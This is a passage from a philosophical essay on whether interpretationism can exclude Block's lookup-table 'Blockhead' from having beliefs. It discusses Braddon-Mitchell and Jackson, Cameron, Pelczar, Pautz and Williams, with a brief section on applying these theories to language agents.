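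In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson trace the intuition to a more respectable source, which is what we already think about people who copy their chess moves from experts or have to look up every square root. Blockhead does everything this way, so by natural extension it would seem to understand nothing.

These familiar cases are less like Blockhead than they look, because in each one a person knowingly consults something, which Child says does not happen in Blockhead. Each person also has plenty of thoughts. The chess player, for example, has to understand the expert's advice and want to follow it. Looking something up does not always count against understanding either. Most adults recall that seven times eight is fifty-six without knowing how the recall works. We still say they understand multiplication, because they can also explain it and use it to check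 a bill. Blockhead could do those things too. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson would answer that it does them by looking up more entries, but then their objection rests on how its whole system of responses works, and the everyday cases alone do not show that this counts against Blockhead.

Their better argument is the causal one, that Blockhead's later states do not develop from its earlier ones the way thoughts do. Cameron answers that the entries in the table need not be Blockhead's beliefs. Its beliefs might exist at a higher level, based on the sub-personal machinery, and be related as beliefs should be. She leaves this open because her thesis sets aside the question of how beliefs cause things. Anyone who accepts that Blockhead thinks will eventually have to answer that question.

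Cameron has two further reasons for distrusting the intuition. One is that people may confuse the thought that Blockhead could not exist with the thought that it would have no mind if it did. The other is our bad record of judging what has a mind. People have denied full mental capacities to members of other races, and many still find it hard to believe that a lump of matter like the brain could think. We might feel differently about Blockhead if it had made us laugh for years, or had spitefully retaliated for a disparaging remark. But if we then learned about the table, we might also feel deceived, like someone who had admired the man with two chessboards.

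Cameron concedes that Blockhead lacks one kind of creativity. Margaret Boden distinguishes having an idea that nobody has had before from having an idea that you could not have had before. Blockhead cannot do the first, since its programmers thought of everything it says, but Cameron thinks it may do the second, which matters more in the philosophy of mind.

Accepting the twin as a believer leaves interpretationism intact, since the expert can correctly ascribe the belief about rain to both Jones and his twin. But she must then accept other strange thinkers too, including the Martian marionette. Dennett welcomes this. He says that if the computer on Mars controls only one body, that person has a silicon brain in an unusual place. If it coordinates several bodies, the Martian program is the agent, and the separate beliefs each body seems to have are really the program's doing. An expert might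 discover which was true by watching whether the bodies worked together. However, Peacocke had already discussed a story of Dennett's in which a brain controls a distant body by radio, and he agreed that this brain thinks. Dennett's reply does not address Peacocke's objection, which was to the way the Martian computer generates behaviour, not to its location.

### Calling the machine impossible

Other defenders of the outside expert do not want to credit Blockhead with a mind, and point out that nobody could ever build one. Block suggests some ways to shrink the table, such as limiting the conversation to Basic English, a simplified form of English with only 850 words, but the table would still be far too large. Suppose that a conversation has twenty remarks of ten words each, and that the judge makes ten of them. There are 850^10 possible remarks, or about 2 × 10^29. The table has to branch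 at each of the judge's ten remarks, which gives 850^100 paths, or about 10^293. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Most of the possible remarks would be gibberish, but the machine needs answers to those too, because a judge can type them.

Dennett has long taken such numbers seriously. In *True Believers* he remarks that the brain, which is finite and fast, must somehow have solved the problem of combinatorial explosion, and he guesses that it did so with a system of representation that can be extended indefinitely. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, went further and described the task of intelligence as averting such an explosion. A blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), calls the possibility of memorised answers the best argument against tests like Turing's. It introduces the same author's reply, a paper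 titled "There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines".

If that is right, look-up tables won't fool an expert who judges from outside in practice, because anything she meets that behaves like Jones in enough situations must work in some other way. This shows that her evidence is good, but interpretationism in Byrne's form is a claim about the concept of belief, so a logically possible counterexample refutes it, whether or not the machine could fit in our universe.

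Block makes the same point about the behaviourist's claim that intelligence is a capacity for sensible replies. He cannot see what evidence could support it as an ordinary empirical hypothesis. A defender might call it a background principle that will prove fruitful in psychology, even if no experiment tests it directly. Block answers that nobody has given any reason to expect this, and that the record of behaviourist psychology suggests otherwise.

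He also argues that the claim would fail as a law of human psychology. If his machine breaks any laws of nature, they are laws of physics, such as those governing how finely matter divides and how fast signals travel. People might still think exactly as they do now even if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. Similarly, people with our psychology could share a world with creatures the size of electrons, who recorded the conversations on tapes small enough to fit into a head. The machine would then exist alongside minds like ours, and Block thinks it would still have no intelligence. This last step will not persuade anyone who already believes that Blockhead thinks.

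Cameron defends interpretationism but agrees that interpretationists should not use the impossibility reply. They hold that our concept of thought is independent of what goes on inside a thinker, so it would be odd for them to say, without some special reason, that the concept depends on how much information fits into a given space.

Block also suggests that, because real people misread sentences, get bored and ramble, a machine that only had to do as well as most people might manage with a fairly small number of trees and some tricks like Weizenbaum's. Such a machine might be physically possible and might fool a human judge, but it would not match Jones in every situation. An expert who knew everything it would do could find where it relied on tricks, so this version is not a problem for the interpretationist.

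Interpretationists could try to make the impossibility part of their theory by adopting Dennett's ban on an explosion of search. But as Block replied to Dennett, that is an internal condition, so an expert who applied it would no longer be judging from outside. He adds that the condition is ad hoc, meaning that it serves only to remove one awkward example, and that other such examples will turn up. He imagines a computer that starts from the positions, velocities and charges of all the particles in your body and calculates how they will move. It controls a robot that does whatever you would do. To continue for a decade instead of an hour, it keeps solving the same equations, so there need be no explosion. Block thinks that when you are doing philosophy, this machine is only calculating the paths of particles.

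He admits that he has not argued fully for this verdict, and it is much less secure than the one about the look-up table. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson count Lin as a thinker even though a man in Dallas works out her every move from a book, so they would probably accept some of Block's simulators too. A ban on explosions might then exclude everything they want to exclude, but nobody could apply it without knowing how the subject works.

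A more cautious defender grants that Blockhead is logically possible but says it is too far from anything we know for our intuitions about it to count for much. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson reply that the case is close to the familiar ones about chess and square roots, but this is only partly true. A better reply to Davidson in particular is that his argument that most of our beliefs must be true relies on an all-knowing interpreter, who is at least as remote as Blockhead. Without such cases, an interpretationist could still say that outward evidence is an excellent guide to belief, but Fodor and Lewis could say that too.

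### Looking for an outward difference

Ben-Yami attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour. According to Cameron, Ben-Yami holds that psychological concepts have behavioural criteria, so people are psychologically the same if their internal differences would never show in their behaviour. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, he claims that Block's example, properly understood, even supports a version of behaviourism.

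Ben-Yami's main comparison is with Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*. Christian stands below Roxane's balcony and woos her with poetic speeches that Cyrano whispers to him, so she thinks he is a poet. Ben-Yami thinks Block's machine is like Christian because it can answer well "only in exceptional circumstances", namely when someone has given it the right answers. If the programmers had made mistakes or entered silly replies, it could not have corrected them. The judge in a Turing test sees too little to discover this. To know what the machine is capable of, she needs to know its history and how it performs in other circumstances.

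Keeping the expert outside works quite well against a machine that only types. Block considers the objection that the machine could not discuss the latest news from the Middle East if the programmers finished their work last year. He replies that an intelligent person might not know the news either, and that the programmers could simulate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for twenty-five years. But someone can rescue Crusoe and tell him what he has missed. If an expert spent a month teaching the machine about recent events, it would fall silent after the first hour, and she could notice that without opening it up.

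Jones's twin does not have this weakness. Its table covers every pattern of light and sound that could reach it, and therefore every newspaper it might read and every lesson it might have. If a neighbour teaches it chess, it will learn at the same rate as Jones would. Ben-Yami asks how the subject would behave in other circumstances, and Jones and his twin would behave the same way in all of them.

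A defender of the outside expert cannot rely on the fact that the twin's table ends after 150 years. The expert might ask what Jones and his twin would each do if he never died of old age, and might think that Jones, unlike the twin, could go on for ever. Block replies that this depends on how human memory works. If we cannot erase old memories, our memories will eventually fill up and normal conversation will stop. If we can erase them, our memories are still finite. Suppose they can hold two hundred years of conversation. Ingenious enough programmers could then write conversations that joined up with their own beginnings after a thousand years, so that the machine looped without ever running out. A being with a far better memory would find the machine intolerably repetitive, but it would find us just as repetitive. Alternatively, tiny creatures inside the machine could go on adding to the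 tapes for ever. They would never hear the questions, so the machine would still be giving the answers.

Ben-Yami's remaining argument is that the twin would have talked nonsense if its programmers had done their work badly. Cameron objects that something similar is true of every thinker. If whatever supports Jones's thinking had gone wrong, he too would have talked nonsense, or not talked at all. Jones and his twin would still behave alike if their surroundings were different. Both might have talked nonsense if they had been made differently, but this does not show that either lacks a capacity now. Ben-Yami might reply that it is much harder to make a table without mistakes than to grow a healthy brain. But then he would be rejecting the twin because its existence was so unlikely, and many genuine thinkers might have been just as unlikely to exist.

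The comparison with Christian is also weaker than it seems. Roxane is wrong to think that he is a poet, but he does have a mind. He may even understand and consider each thought as he repeats it. We can explain why the poetry isn't his by saying that he listens to Cyrano and decides to say the same thing. Blockhead does not listen to its programmers or decide to trust them, and need not know that they exist. The case of Christian therefore shows how someone can have thoughts without deserving credit for his words.

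Since the twin behaves like Jones in every present and future situation, the only outward difference Ben-Yami can point to is in the past.

### Asking where the table came from

Interpreters often use a subject's history. Someone who knows that Jones once spent a night in wet clothes will better understand why he takes an umbrella. So perhaps the expert could learn how the twin came to exist, and reject it because other people chose its responses.

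She may not be able to learn this and remain outside. If she watches the programmers write the table on to a chip and put it into the twin's head, she learns how the twin works just as surely as if she had opened its head afterwards. Even if she is told only that they chose its responses in advance, she learns something about how it produces them. The programmers' identities and intentions might count as outward facts, but the design of what they made would not.

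Even if the expert may know all this, she still needs a reason to think it matters. Child suggests that Blockhead's intelligence may seem parasitic because such a thing can exist only if others have been intelligent before it, so not every thinker could be like that. Cameron does not see why this should prevent Blockhead from thinking. She points out that some religious believers hold that God settled every human thought and action in advance. They may worry about whether people are then responsible for what they do, but they do not conclude that nobody thinks. Dennett cannot justify the condition by appealing to prediction either, because the expert can predict the twin by ascribing beliefs to it just as well as she can predict Jones.

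Block's example of a look-up machine produced by cosmic accident is even more damaging. Suppose the twin has an exact double whose table came together by chance. An expert who rejects the twin because people wrote its table has no such reason to reject the double. She would have to say that one thinks and the other does not, although they are identical inside and out, and hardly anyone on either side of the debate would agree.

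A thought experiment of Davidson's suggests a condition that would also exclude the double. Lightning strikes a log in a swamp and by chance produces a perfect replica of Davidson, which behaves just as he does. Davidson denies that this Swampman has any thoughts. As Cameron explains it, what our thoughts are about depends partly on what we have dealt with in the past, and the Swampman has not dealt with anything. Child applies this to Blockhead. Its dispositions do not come from causal interaction with the things it seems to be thinking about, so an interpreter should not take it to be thinking about them. On this view, the accidental double cannot believe anything about umbrellas when it first appears, because it has never come across one.

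This condition suits Davidson's theory because his radical interpreter connects a speaker's words with events around the speaker. But Cameron raises several difficulties. First, she suspects, without arguing for it, that Swampman would be a thinker as soon as he started to act like Davidson. If she is right, the condition is wrong.

The condition is also less effective against the twin than against its accidental double. The programmers knew what to put in the table because they had seen rain and umbrellas, so umbrellas are causally connected, through the programmers, to what the twin says about them. An expert who knew about the programmers' dealings with the world could use this connection to interpret the twin. Davidson's defenders might call it the wrong kind of connection, but they must not exclude too much, since most of us have beliefs about ancient Rome only because other people told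 us about it, and some of our ideas may be innate. The condition applies more easily to the marionette. If the Martians wrote their program from human neurophysiology and never visited Earth, they may have had no contact with the things that the Body talks about.

A further problem is that the Swampman could acquire a history of dealing with people and things by walking into town and living Davidson's life for several years. Cameron could not find an explicit statement by Davidson about whether the Swampman would then have become a thinker. If he would, then so could Blockhead and the marionette, given enough time. Even if someone insists that the Swampman could never make up for starting without such a history, Cameron can change the other examples to include one from the start. The marionette can begin as a baby's body under the computer's control and seem to learn about each thing before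 it talks about it, and a Blockhead can go through a childhood in the same way.

The childhood and the accident can be combined. A table covering Jones's whole life forms by chance in the head of something otherwise like the newborn Jones. It grows up in his street, gets caught in the same showers, and first says "umbrella" when somebody hands it one. No programmer thought up its remarks, and it has met everything it talks about. An expert who knows its whole history but not how it works will have to conclude that it believes it is going to rain, while Block would say that it has no more intelligence than a toaster.

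A defender of the historical condition could return to Child's requirement that a thinker's dispositions must *result* from its interactions with things. Cameron thinks that a Blockhead with a childhood meets this requirement, since its dispositions at any time depend on everything that has happened to it. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson would disagree, because in their view its responses were in the table all along and its childhood only determined which of them were used. Information about that childhood can't settle the matter, because Jones had the same one. The expert would have to look inside the subject to find out how past events affect what it does now. If she may not, she has to accept this Blockhead, and the interpretationist must fall back on Cameron's original reply, which leaves unanswered how the machine's beliefs could cause one another.

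## What an expert would have to look for inside

Interpretationists who cannot believe that Jones's Blockhead twin thinks have to let the expert look inside it. According to premises 4 and 5 of the dilemma, she will then reject the twin because of how its states are causally organised, using a condition that everyone implicitly accepts. But philosophers have proposed several internal conditions that would exclude the twin, and not all of them concern causal organisation. If one that doesn't is right, interpretationists can exclude the twin without becoming common-sense functionalists. The condition must also count everyone who does think as a thinker, which is harder than excluding Blockhead.

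### A list of defeaters

The smallest change is to give the expert a list of facts that would cancel her verdict, which Byrne calls defeaters. He suggests this when he explains why interpretationism need not be a form of behaviourism. Perhaps we would stop regarding someone as a believer, however convincingly he behaved, if we discovered that he was a hollow shell controlled from Mars. If so, Byrne says, we can tell the expert whether her subject is such a shell. She otherwise interprets him from outward facts as before. To exclude the twin, an interpretationist would add the use of a look-up table to the list.

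Not every fact can go on the list. Suppose that Peacocke's Martian marionette lacks beliefs because thinking beings control it. The expert would then have to know whether a subject's controllers think, and interpretationists cannot give her facts of that kind at the start. She could try to find out by interpreting the Martians, but they might seem to be marionettes controlled from Venus, and the Venusians might seem to be controlled from Pluto. She could not be sure about any of these beings until she was sure about their apparent controllers, so if the chain never ended, she would never reach a final verdict about any of them.

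Byrne avoids this regress by taking the puppeteers out of the story. He thinks that shrinking the computer and putting it in the marionette's skull should not change our opinion of the marionette's mental life. If so, the Martians' intentions are irrelevant, and any defeater must be a fact about how the computer works, which we can describe without mentioning anyone's thoughts. (Byrne also thinks it debatable whether the marionette lacks beliefs.) The same goes for Blockhead. If the defeater were that other people had thought of its responses, the expert would have to find out whether its programmers were thinkers or were themselves following tables that others had written. She would not have to do so if the defeater were just that Blockhead uses a table.

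This list is hardly a theory of mind, because it gives only some ways of failing to be a thinker. A stone contains no lookup table and isn't controlled from Mars, but it still has no beliefs. The account therefore relies mostly on the expert's judgement to determine what has beliefs. Ruling out lookup tables also implies nothing about how beliefs and desires cause one another, so an interpretationist who added only this list could accept premise 4 and reject premise 5.

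It is hard to know when the list is complete. If it ended with "and anything else that would show that the subject has no beliefs", the expert could never be wrong and the theory would be trivial. Byrne, following Crispin Wright, warns against describing an ideal judge as someone who has "whatever it takes" to be right. But without that catch-all item, someone may always invent a machine that the list fails to exclude.

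The items on the list also need limits. Block's smaller machine combines some stored conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's, and most people answer seven times eight from memory. To say how much looking up is too much, an interpretationist has to explain what is wrong with looking answers up. That explanation would then be the real internal condition, and the items on the list would only be its consequences.

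### Efficiency and compression

Perhaps what is wrong with Blockhead is that it is far too inefficient. Computer scientists classify methods by how fast the resources they need grow as the input gets longer. For an input of *n* digits, one method might need 2^*n* steps and another *n*². At a trillion steps a second, an input of 100 digits would take the first method about 40 billion years and the second a hundred-millionth of a second. Blockhead's table grows exponentially, like the first method's steps, with the length of the life it has to cover. Interpretationists could adopt a requirement of efficiency without borrowing from common-sense functionalism, because the requirement concerns resources and not the causal roles of beliefs and desires.

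Block thought that such a requirement was ad hoc. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that efficiency has nothing to do with whether a system thinks. He defends a version of input-output functionalism, so he holds that Blockhead has beliefs. Warm-blooded animals use more energy than cold-blooded ones to maintain a viable temperature, but they still regulate their temperature. In the same way, Pelczar says, Blockhead may just have a mind that takes a lot of energy to run. He imagines a world whose laws make a human brain use much more energy than a look-up table, but where energy is so plentiful that people have brains that work like ours anyway. Those people would surely think. He also finds no minimum level of efficiency for having a mind. Creatures with our abilities and more efficient brains would be wrong to conclude that we have no intelligence.

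Pelczar replies similarly to Jens Kipper, who holds that a system is intelligent in proportion to how much it relies on data compression (conveying the same information in less space). According to Pelczar, compression is valuable only because it saves resources, so if thinkers need not be efficient, they need not compress information.

This reply is too quick, because compression can do more than save space. In the toy conversation about the cold, the programmers wrote 120 separate replies. They could instead have stored two facts once, that the character is a little cold and that he has opened the window to let out smoke, and built a machine that worked out its replies from them. The machine would need less storage, and changing the fact about the window would change all the replies that depended on it. This shared dependence is a more plausible sign of thought than the saving of space,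 and it is close to what Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson find missing in Blockhead.

### Later thoughts that come from earlier ones

Their condition is that a thinker's later states must depend on the content of its earlier ones. Pelczar objects that Blockhead meets this condition. In his version, a computer running an Excel workbook replaces the brain in a human body. Each sheet has three columns. The computer finds the current state of the senses in the first column, sends the movement listed in the second to the muscles, and opens the sheet whose number is in the third. With only one sheet, the same stimulus would always produce the same response, and the body could never learn. With enough sheets it can learn, because its whole history helps determine which sheet is open. Pelczar concludes that the only difference that could matter between Blockhead and us is that someone has written down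 all its possible responses in advance.

Pelczar then argues that this difference doesn't matter. Suppose that before you were born, a demon wrote down in a notebook how your brain would respond to each stimulus at every stage it could reach. The notebook would not stop you from thinking. Now suppose also that your brain's states cannot produce one another. Instead, at every moment, the demon finds the page that matches your brain's past states and current stimulus, and puts your brain into the state described there. Many early modern philosophers believed that God connects all causes and effects in roughly this way. They may have been wrong, but if they had been right, they would still have had beliefs. Pelczar sees no appreciable difference between a brain assisted by the demon and Blockhead's.

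Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson could reply that the demon responds to the state of your brain. If someone replaced your belief that it will rain with the belief that it will stay dry, the demon would turn to a different page, and you would expect the cricket to go ahead. On this view, the demon passes on the effects of your thoughts. Blockhead's workbook is more like the toy table, since changing a movement in the second column doesn't affect which sheet the computer opens next.

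Pelczar could answer that the right comparison is with moving the computer to a different sheet, which would change everything that followed. If Blockhead believes that it will rain by being at a certain sheet, its later states do depend on that belief. The disagreement is about what sort of dependence everyday psychology requires.

Pelczar's account of reasoning makes the choice clearer. He accepts that someone who infers a conclusion must believe it because they believe the premises. But if Jones's beliefs about rain and cricket caused a stroke that happened to leave him believing there would be no cricket, he would not have inferred it. Pelczar suggests, as one possible account, that Jones infers the conclusion if he believes it in every nearby possible situation in which he believes the premises. In the stroke case Jones fails this test, because the stroke could easily have had other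 effects. If Blockhead's beliefs are just patterns in how it is disposed to respond, it can pass the test, because its programmers made sure that the patterns went together.

But two things can reliably go together without one causing the other, as a falling barometer and a coming storm do. When we say that Jones expects no cricket because he expects rain, we seem to mean that the second expectation produced the first, not just that he wouldn't have had the first without the second. If so, everyday psychology supports Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson. Their condition excludes Blockhead for a reason most people would recognise, and the condition is plainly functional because it concerns what mental states cause.

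Block's views give some support to the claim that the condition is part of common sense. He leaves much of the nature of intelligence to science, but he thinks the word also carries a minimal requirement, which look-up machines don't meet. He compares it to the name "Moses", whose bearer might turn out to have been an Egyptian fig merchant who told tall tales about himself, but could hardly turn out to have been a brick. Block therefore treats Blockhead's fault as something our concept of intelligence already rules out. However, he describes the fault as a lack of "richness" in its processing, which may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He doesn't describe it as a failure of thoughts to cause one another.

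### Machines that calculate a person

Block's simulators show how much depends on this difference. Besides the computers that simulate your particles and your psychology, he imagines one that uses a perfected neurological theory to calculate how the current states of your neurons will change. Each computer controls a robot that behaves as you would, and Block thinks all three are arguably unintelligent.

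All three seem to pass the test that Blockhead fails. Suppose that the neuron simulator stores the activity of each of your neurons as a number. It calculates the numbers for each moment from those for the moment before, and nobody has written them in advance. If someone changed the numbers that correspond to your belief that it will rain, the simulator would then calculate different numbers for your belief about the cricket, and the robot might set off for the ground. The particle simulator would do the same in finer detail. It might take trillions of numbers to represent one belief, but they would still affect what came later.

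Block says that some machines that manipulate symbols are unintelligent because their states do not cause one another as our mental states do. It is hard to see why this would be true of the simulators. He may mean that the stored numbers don't act on one another directly, because the computer has to read them and write new ones. But then he would also have to deny that you could think with the demon's help, since the demon comes between your earlier and later states in the same way. Block also says that manipulating a description of thinking is not obviously thinking. This is true, but common-sense functionalists hold that anything with the right causes and effects is a belief, and a description can have causes and effects too.

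A comparison in *Four Challenges to Functionalism* suggests a fuller reply to Block's claim that the particle simulator is only calculating. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson use it to explain how the man in Dallas can work out Lin's every move from his book without sharing her belief that she is entering Kowloon. An Apple computer can run a program that imitates another company's processor, so that a Windows desktop appears in one of its own windows. Windows has information about which menus are open on that desktop, but the Apple system doesn't, even though its calculations produce them. It is correct to describe the machine both as imitating a processor and as running Windows. If that is right, Block's computer could likewise be thinking about philosophy by calculating the paths of particles.

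Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson hold that if the people of China passed signals to one another in the pattern of someone's brain but had no robot to control, the system would not have a mental life like ours. The people would merely be processing numbers with no natural connection to anything outside. Some of the resistance to Block's simulators may come from picturing a room full of equations and forgetting the robot. All three of Block's machines have robots, so Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's view gives them no clear reason to reject any of them, and they explicitly accept a simulation that works neuron by neuron.

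An expert who tests for causal dependence will therefore reject Blockhead and probably accept the simulators. If she agrees with Block that neither is intelligent, she needs something else to look for, but Block doubts that all such unintelligent machines share any interesting kind of processing. She would again have to rely on a list of defeaters. That would save interpretationism from collapse, but no principle would determine what belongs on the list. The case for including the simulators is also weak, since many people who find it obvious that Blockhead does not think have no firm opinion about a machine that tracks every neuron in someone's brain.

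### A separate state for each belief

Robert Williams requires more than causal dependence in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). He holds that the correct interpretation of a subject is the one that makes the subject most rational, given its evidence and dispositions to act. If this were applied directly to whole people, Jones and a Blockhead twin would apparently get the same beliefs, because they have the same dispositions. Williams therefore assigns beliefs to states inside a subject. As Pautz explains in *Varieties of Interpretationism about Belief and Desire* (2021), a thinker must then have a separate inner state for each of its core beliefs, and these states must come causally between experience and behaviour. Core beliefs are roughly those that someone holds explicitly, as opposed to the countless things they would agree to if asked.

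This condition excludes Blockhead. Jones's belief about the rain and his belief about the cricket are separate states, and each can have its own effects. His Blockhead twin has only its place in the lookup table, and that one state would have to be both beliefs and everything else the twin seems to think.

Pautz argues that the condition also excludes beings who obviously have beliefs. In his example, you are a *Homo habilis*, an early human, with a distinct brain state for each of your simple beliefs. In another possible world you have a twin with the same experiences and the same dispositions to behave. The twin's brain is a connectionist network, in which many simple units influence one another and no separate part or pattern corresponds to any one belief. Your twin vividly sees a tomato and reaches for it. Pautz thinks the twin surely believes that something red and round is in front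 of it. He adds that if your own brain switched between the two designs every hour, you would not notice. It is implausible that you would keep losing all your beliefs and regaining them.

In Pautz's next case, the twin has no brain. What reaches its sense organs directly causes its experiences, which directly affect how its body moves. There are no other states in between, not even in an immaterial soul. Its conscious life is just like yours. It uses language as you do, and it may accept that either snow is white or purple pigs can fly because it accepts that snow is white. Pautz says that if you discovered you were like this, you should not conclude that you had no beliefs.

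Pautz's remaining case concerns belief. Williams supposes that the inner states of actual human beings are sentences in a hidden language of thought. Suppose that the inner words for red and green change places throughout your mind for ten seconds. Grass and tomatoes look the same to you as ever, and you speak and act exactly as you would have otherwise. Williams interprets each inner word in whatever way makes you most rational overall, so the word that normally means red still means red during those ten seconds. You would therefore briefly believe that grass looks red, without any sign of it. Pautz thinks it clear that your beliefs would stay the same and that only the states underlying them would change.

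In a review of Williams's book, Pautz gives a similar example that does not depend on a language of thought. Sally is an early human with no language. All her life, seeing a lion has put her into state N, and N has made her run away. Late in her life, a pebble puts her into N just once, and she reaches for the pebble. Williams's theory apparently implies that for a moment she secretly believes there is a lion in front of her, though nothing she experiences or is disposed to do fits this belief.

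The connectionist twin need not threaten common-sense functionalism. A Ramsey sentence requires there to be states with certain causes and effects, but it need not require each state to be a separate part of the brain, just as being hot and being heavy are both states of a whole saucepan. As Pautz notes, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson assign beliefs to whole subjects and add a condition about causes to exclude Blockhead. The brainless twin is a greater problem, because only its experiences and its dispositions to behave seem available to fill the roles of its simple beliefs about tomatoes. If Pautz is right that it has such beliefs, the usual functionalist definitions are too narrow as well.

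Functionalists who allow a belief to be a state of the whole system must avoid counting Blockhead as a believer. They might otherwise say that the twin believes it will rain whenever it is at any of the vast number of places in the table from which Jones-like umbrella behaviour follows. To exclude this, they need the idea that thoughts produce one another. A connectionist network does not keep its beliefs in separate places, but it reuses the same connections, so changing them enough to alter one belief would also alter many later responses. In a table, each entry is used at only one point in one possible history, and changing it affects nothing else. Causal dependence can therefore distinguish the connectionist twin from Blockhead, which Williams's condition cannot do.

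### Williams's reply

In *Reply to Critics*, Williams (2021) accepts that Pautz's connectionist and brainless twins could have beliefs, at least on some ways of filling in the details. He withdraws the requirement that each belief be a separate state. But he does not accept Pautz's wider conclusion that hidden processes never matter if experience, behaviour, inner speech and the causal connections between them stay the same.

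His counterexample is a pseudo-Blockhead, which has all of Sally's conscious experiences and does everything she does, but whose hidden workings look up its responses in a giant table. Williams thinks it is still "as dumb as a toaster". Pautz's test of switching every hour does little to settle the matter. If Sally's brain alternated between its usual workings and a table, with the same experiences throughout, she would not notice that either. Pautz could conclude that she would keep her beliefs, but anyone who rejects Blockhead because of its table will conclude that people can fail to notice a very important change.

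Pautz might deny that the pseudo-Blockhead has the same causal connections as Sally. Williams replies that this depends on what counts as a connection. If an experience only has to occur somewhere in an action's causal history, the pseudo-Blockhead has the right connections. If the hidden steps between the experience and the action also matter, Pautz's theory depends on hidden processes after all. Either way, conscious experience alone does not explain what is wrong with using a table.

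Williams then offers a new version of his theory, in which different kinds of creature need different kinds of interpretation. If a creature thinks in something like sentences, its interpreter should assign meanings to the parts of those sentences. If it thinks with something like maps, the interpreter should treat its states as maps. In other cases, the interpreter may have to assign beliefs to the creature as a whole. Williams calls the most detailed set of possible interpretations that suits a creature its "tailored" space. The creature has whatever beliefs the most rationalising interpretation in that space assigns to it.

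According to Williams, this still excludes Blockhead, because its inner states differ too much from Sally's for one detailed interpretation to fit both. But that shows only that Blockhead doesn't share Sally's detailed interpretation. Williams also holds that every detailed interpretation yields a simple list of what the subject believes and desires, and two creatures with different inner workings can have the same list. This is how his new theory accommodates Pautz's connectionist twin. If Blockhead has a space of its own, in which the interpreter assigns beliefs to it as a whole, the most rationalising interpretation will presumably give it Sally's beliefs. To avoid this result, Williams has to explain why a connectionist network has a suitable space and Blockhead doesn't. The obvious answer is that Blockhead's states do not produce one another in the right way.

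Work on language models raises the same choice about what to examine. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies interpretationism to language agents, programs that use a language model to form and carry out plans. One such agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It had many conversations over a day, and ascribing that goal to it explains why the party gradually took shape. The paper allows an interpretationist to add conditions on belief only if an interpreter could notice them without knowing the agent's inner cognitive structure. By contrast, Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines both dispositions to act and internal representations. Evidence of such representations could help an expert exclude a look-up table, but Pautz's connectionist twin is a reason not to require a representation for each belief. In *Propositional Interpretability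 in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers suggests defining generalised versions of belief and desire that do not depend on the details of the human case, so that AI systems could have them too. He leaves consciousness as a harder question, whereas Pautz holds that belief requires it.

### A link to conscious experience

Pautz assigns beliefs to whole subjects or, for more sophisticated beliefs, to the public sentences they accept. To exclude Blockhead, he requires a thinker to have conscious experiences that are about things, and its beliefs to have the right causal and inferential connections to those experiences. He describes Blockhead as an unconscious robot, so on his view it has no beliefs, however intelligently it behaves.

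In this theory, experiences give people reasons for beliefs and desires. When it looks to Sally as if there is something red and round in front of her, she has a reason to believe that there is. When she is in terrible pain, she has a reason to want it to stop. The best interpretation assigns her beliefs and desires that fit these reasons as well as her behaviour. Pautz thinks this explains why it is so hard to have a vivid experience of a tomato without believing that anything red is there.

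It also explains why some behaviour should not count as evidence of belief. Suppose a hidden mechanism in Sally's brain detects when there are exactly 1,920,762,973 grains of sand in front of her and makes her decide to scratch her head. An interpreter who looked only at her dispositions might say she believes there are exactly that many grains and wants to scratch her head whenever there are. But to Sally it just looks like a lot of sand. Pautz concludes that she has no belief about the exact number, because nothing in her experience gives her a reason for one.

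Both the connectionist twin and the brainless twin meet the condition, since Pautz stipulates that they have the same experiences as you. But the condition may exclude too much. Zombies are imaginary beings who are physically just like us but feel nothing. Pelczar remarks that if they are possible, there is a clear sense in which some of them are more intelligent than others and some believe that the Earth is flat. Pautz would have to say that none of them believes anything. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's objection to Blockhead has nothing to do with feeling, so on their view Blockhead would still lack intelligence if it felt something, as long as it kept using its table.

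The pseudo-Blockhead supports them on this point. If people reject Blockhead only because they assume it is unconscious, they should change their minds once they learn that it has experiences, but many would probably still object to the table. Pautz can appeal to his requirement that beliefs be properly connected to experience, but then he would be excluding the pseudo-Blockhead because of its causal organisation. His theory would include something very like Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's condition, with consciousness as a further requirement.

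That further requirement could still keep the theory from being a form of functionalism. If no causal role is enough for conscious experience, no description of causal roles could cover everything that belief requires, and premise 5 would be at best partly true. The expert would also need a new kind of evidence. Byrne gives her only facts that do not presuppose that anything is about anything, whereas Pautz starts from experiences of red and round things. The expert would therefore begin by knowing part of Sally's mind, but interpretation would still be a substantial task, since knowing how things look to Sally is not the same as knowing what she believes.

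Common-sense functionalists can resist this by claiming that experiences are functional states too. In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson consider the view that the meanings of mental words guarantee that anything with the right functional organisation has experiences. Zombies would then be impossible in the way that a wrong answer in mathematics is. A student may sincerely believe that a curve crosses an axis at 1 and 2, then do the calculation and see that it could only have been 2 and 3. One of the two finds this reply very attractive, though they admit that it is hard to say what further clarity would stop zombies from seeming possible.

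They also describe a more cautious view, on which experiences are the non-physical states that dualists believe in, if those states exist, and otherwise whatever states fill the right causal roles. Someone who accepted both this view and Pautz's condition could not tell from the concept of belief alone whether the resulting theory was a kind of functionalism, because that would depend on whether dualism is true.

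## Whether the expert can be removed from the theory

Suppose interpretationists settle on an internal condition that excludes Blockhead, such as the requirement that a thinker's later states develop from its earlier ones, and have the expert check whether a subject meets it. According to premise 6 of the dilemma, her verdict then adds nothing to what makes someone a believer. Interpretationists have to show that it adds something.

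### Euthyphro's question

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks Euthyphro what piety is. Euthyphro's best answer is that pious acts are those that all the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love these acts because they are pious, or they are pious because the gods love them. Euthyphro says that the gods love them because they are pious. Socrates replies that, in that case, the gods' love cannot be what makes the acts pious. Even if the gods love all pious acts and no others, Euthyphro has only said something true of piety, not what piety is.

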